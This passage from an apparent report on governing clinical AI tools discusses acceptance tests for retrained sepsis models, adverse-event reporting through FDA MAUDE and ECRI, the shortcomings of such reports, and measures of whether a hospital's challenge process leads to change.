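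A hospital can also reject a retrained model that misses too many cases. *AEGIS* describes a procedure that tests each new version on a fixed set of patients whose data developers keep out of training. In the sepsis example, it rejects a version if sensitivity is below 65%. It sends a version for clinical review if sensitivity is below 66% or if *specificity*, the share of patients without sepsis for whom the model raises no alert, is below 60%. The researchers ran 11 rounds on public data, with a test set of 4,067 patients, and present the results as a test of the procedure, not of the model's fitness for patients.

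Such a floor would catch a general loss of sensitivity. It could miss a loss confined to the invented night-time patients, because they are a small part of the total. A hospital should therefore also set floors for particular shifts and patient groups. It should not use dismissals to label the test set, because a model that has learned to copy wrong dismissals will then pass.

### Reporting to makers and regulators

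A hospital that finds a fault in a model can protect its own patients, but other hospitals may be running the same version. In the United States, the FDA collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must normally report an event within 30 days of learning of it, even a malfunction that harmed nobody if a repeat would probably kill or seriously injure someone. These duties apply only to software that counts as a medical device. Clinicians and patients may report voluntarily. The British equivalent is the Yellow Card scheme.

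In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 about devices that use AI. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, mainly a system that identifies microbes and a home glucose monitor. Some reports describe failures that this kind of database is well suited to record, because someone can identify the fault even if nobody was harmed. For example, two users of a platform for watching heart monitors remotely reported that it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

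Errors in a model's estimates are much harder to report. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease the patient turns out not to have. The device may not have malfunctioned, since one in five patients correctly given an 80% chance will not have the disease. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is overestimating the risk, and no single report could show this. Missed cases are also hard to report. A sepsis model with a sensitivity of 60% misses 40 of every 100 septic patients when it works as intended, so a nurse who finds one of them has no obvious malfunction to report.

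Babic and colleagues also note that clinicians who find a tool useless may ignore it without anyone reporting it. The problem categories don't help much either. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* uses an international scheme with 27 top-level device problems, and one category covers both ordinary programs and AI systems.

Many reports lack basic facts. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, 32% gave no date, and 73% did not make clear whether the reporter was a health professional. The category can also be wrong. Both reports classified as deaths concerned users of the glucose monitor, but neither attributed the death to the device. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment, and the company traced the error to one of its analysts, not the software.

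Reports about other devices have similar faults. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study of 6,308 summary reports about all kinds of device. Makers combine several events in each summary report. In 57% of the reports, the maker identified no problem with the device or its use, and 55% arrived after the 30-day deadline. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes an earlier analysis, which found more than 400,000 reports that makers sent over six months after learning of the event.

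A low count is therefore weak evidence that a device is safe. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse events for only 36 (5.2%) of the devices it examined. The others may be safe, little used, or badly reported. High counts are also hard to interpret. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes a surgical navigation system that had eight reports before its maker added AI and at least 100 afterwards. The current owner says the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. Without the number of operations in each period, nobody can tell from the counts whether the risk rose.

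Hospitals can make their own reports more useful. *From model failure to system harm* proposes that a report include the product version, the state of the inputs, the output, what the user did next, the patient group affected and, where possible, how many patients were exposed. If the report concerns a missing alert, the hospital could attach the log and state how many patients the model scored that month. It should also ask the maker whether other customers have reported the same fault, and have the next contract require the maker to answer that question.

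In the United States, ECRI offers another route for reporting problems. In August, ECRI (2026) extended its free, confidential reporting network to errors and near misses that involve AI, and it tells each person who reports what its investigation found. In its survey of 124 respondents, mostly managers of quality, safety or risk, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they thought wrong or misleading, and another 35% weren't sure whether they had, which may help explain why reports are scarce. Schabacker says the FDA has contracted ECRI to help develop a way to track how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. That could reveal errors that single reports can't, but he gave no timetable.

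### Measuring whether the channel works

A hospital can have a committee, a telephone number and a reporting form and still change nothing when people challenge its automated monitoring. Five measures would help show whether challenges lead to changes.

| Measure | What to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a human reply | Minutes for a patient in possible danger, days for a request to change the system | A quick refusal counts as much as a quick examination |
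| Share of challenges upheld | A share well away from both 0% and 100% | A low share may mean poor challenges or defensive reviewers, and a high one may mean that people speak up only when certain |
| Correctness of a sample of dismissals | Few errors when independent physicians read the charts | The sample contains only alerts, so it can't reveal silences |
| Use by patient group and staff grade | Challenges from every group and grade, including junior and night staff | A group may challenge rarely because its care is good or because its members are afraid |
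| Changes made | Changes that a later check found to have helped | A count rewards small, easy changes, such as raising a threshold |

The hospital should report the slowest reply times as well as the median. If 19 callers wait ten minutes and one waits until morning, the median is still ten minutes. An automatic acknowledgement shouldn't count as a reply.

Small samples of dismissals can also make the error rate look higher or lower than it is. If physicians review 100 dismissals and find five wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%, so nine errors in the next sample would not establish that staff had become more careless. The committee could pool several samples, or draw more of each sample from high-scoring alerts, where a wrong dismissal probably does the most harm.

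A hospital can't easily tell whether its override rate is unusual, because few hospitals publish theirs. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* found that none of the studies it reviewed reported how often clinicians agreed with or overrode the system's recommendations. That review covered primary care rather than hospital wards, but hospitals may still have to ask each other for these figures.

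For each change, the committee should write down beforehand what it expects to happen and when it will check. If it raises a threshold so that nurses answer alerts faster, and they are no faster three months later, it should restore the old threshold and tell the people who asked for the change.
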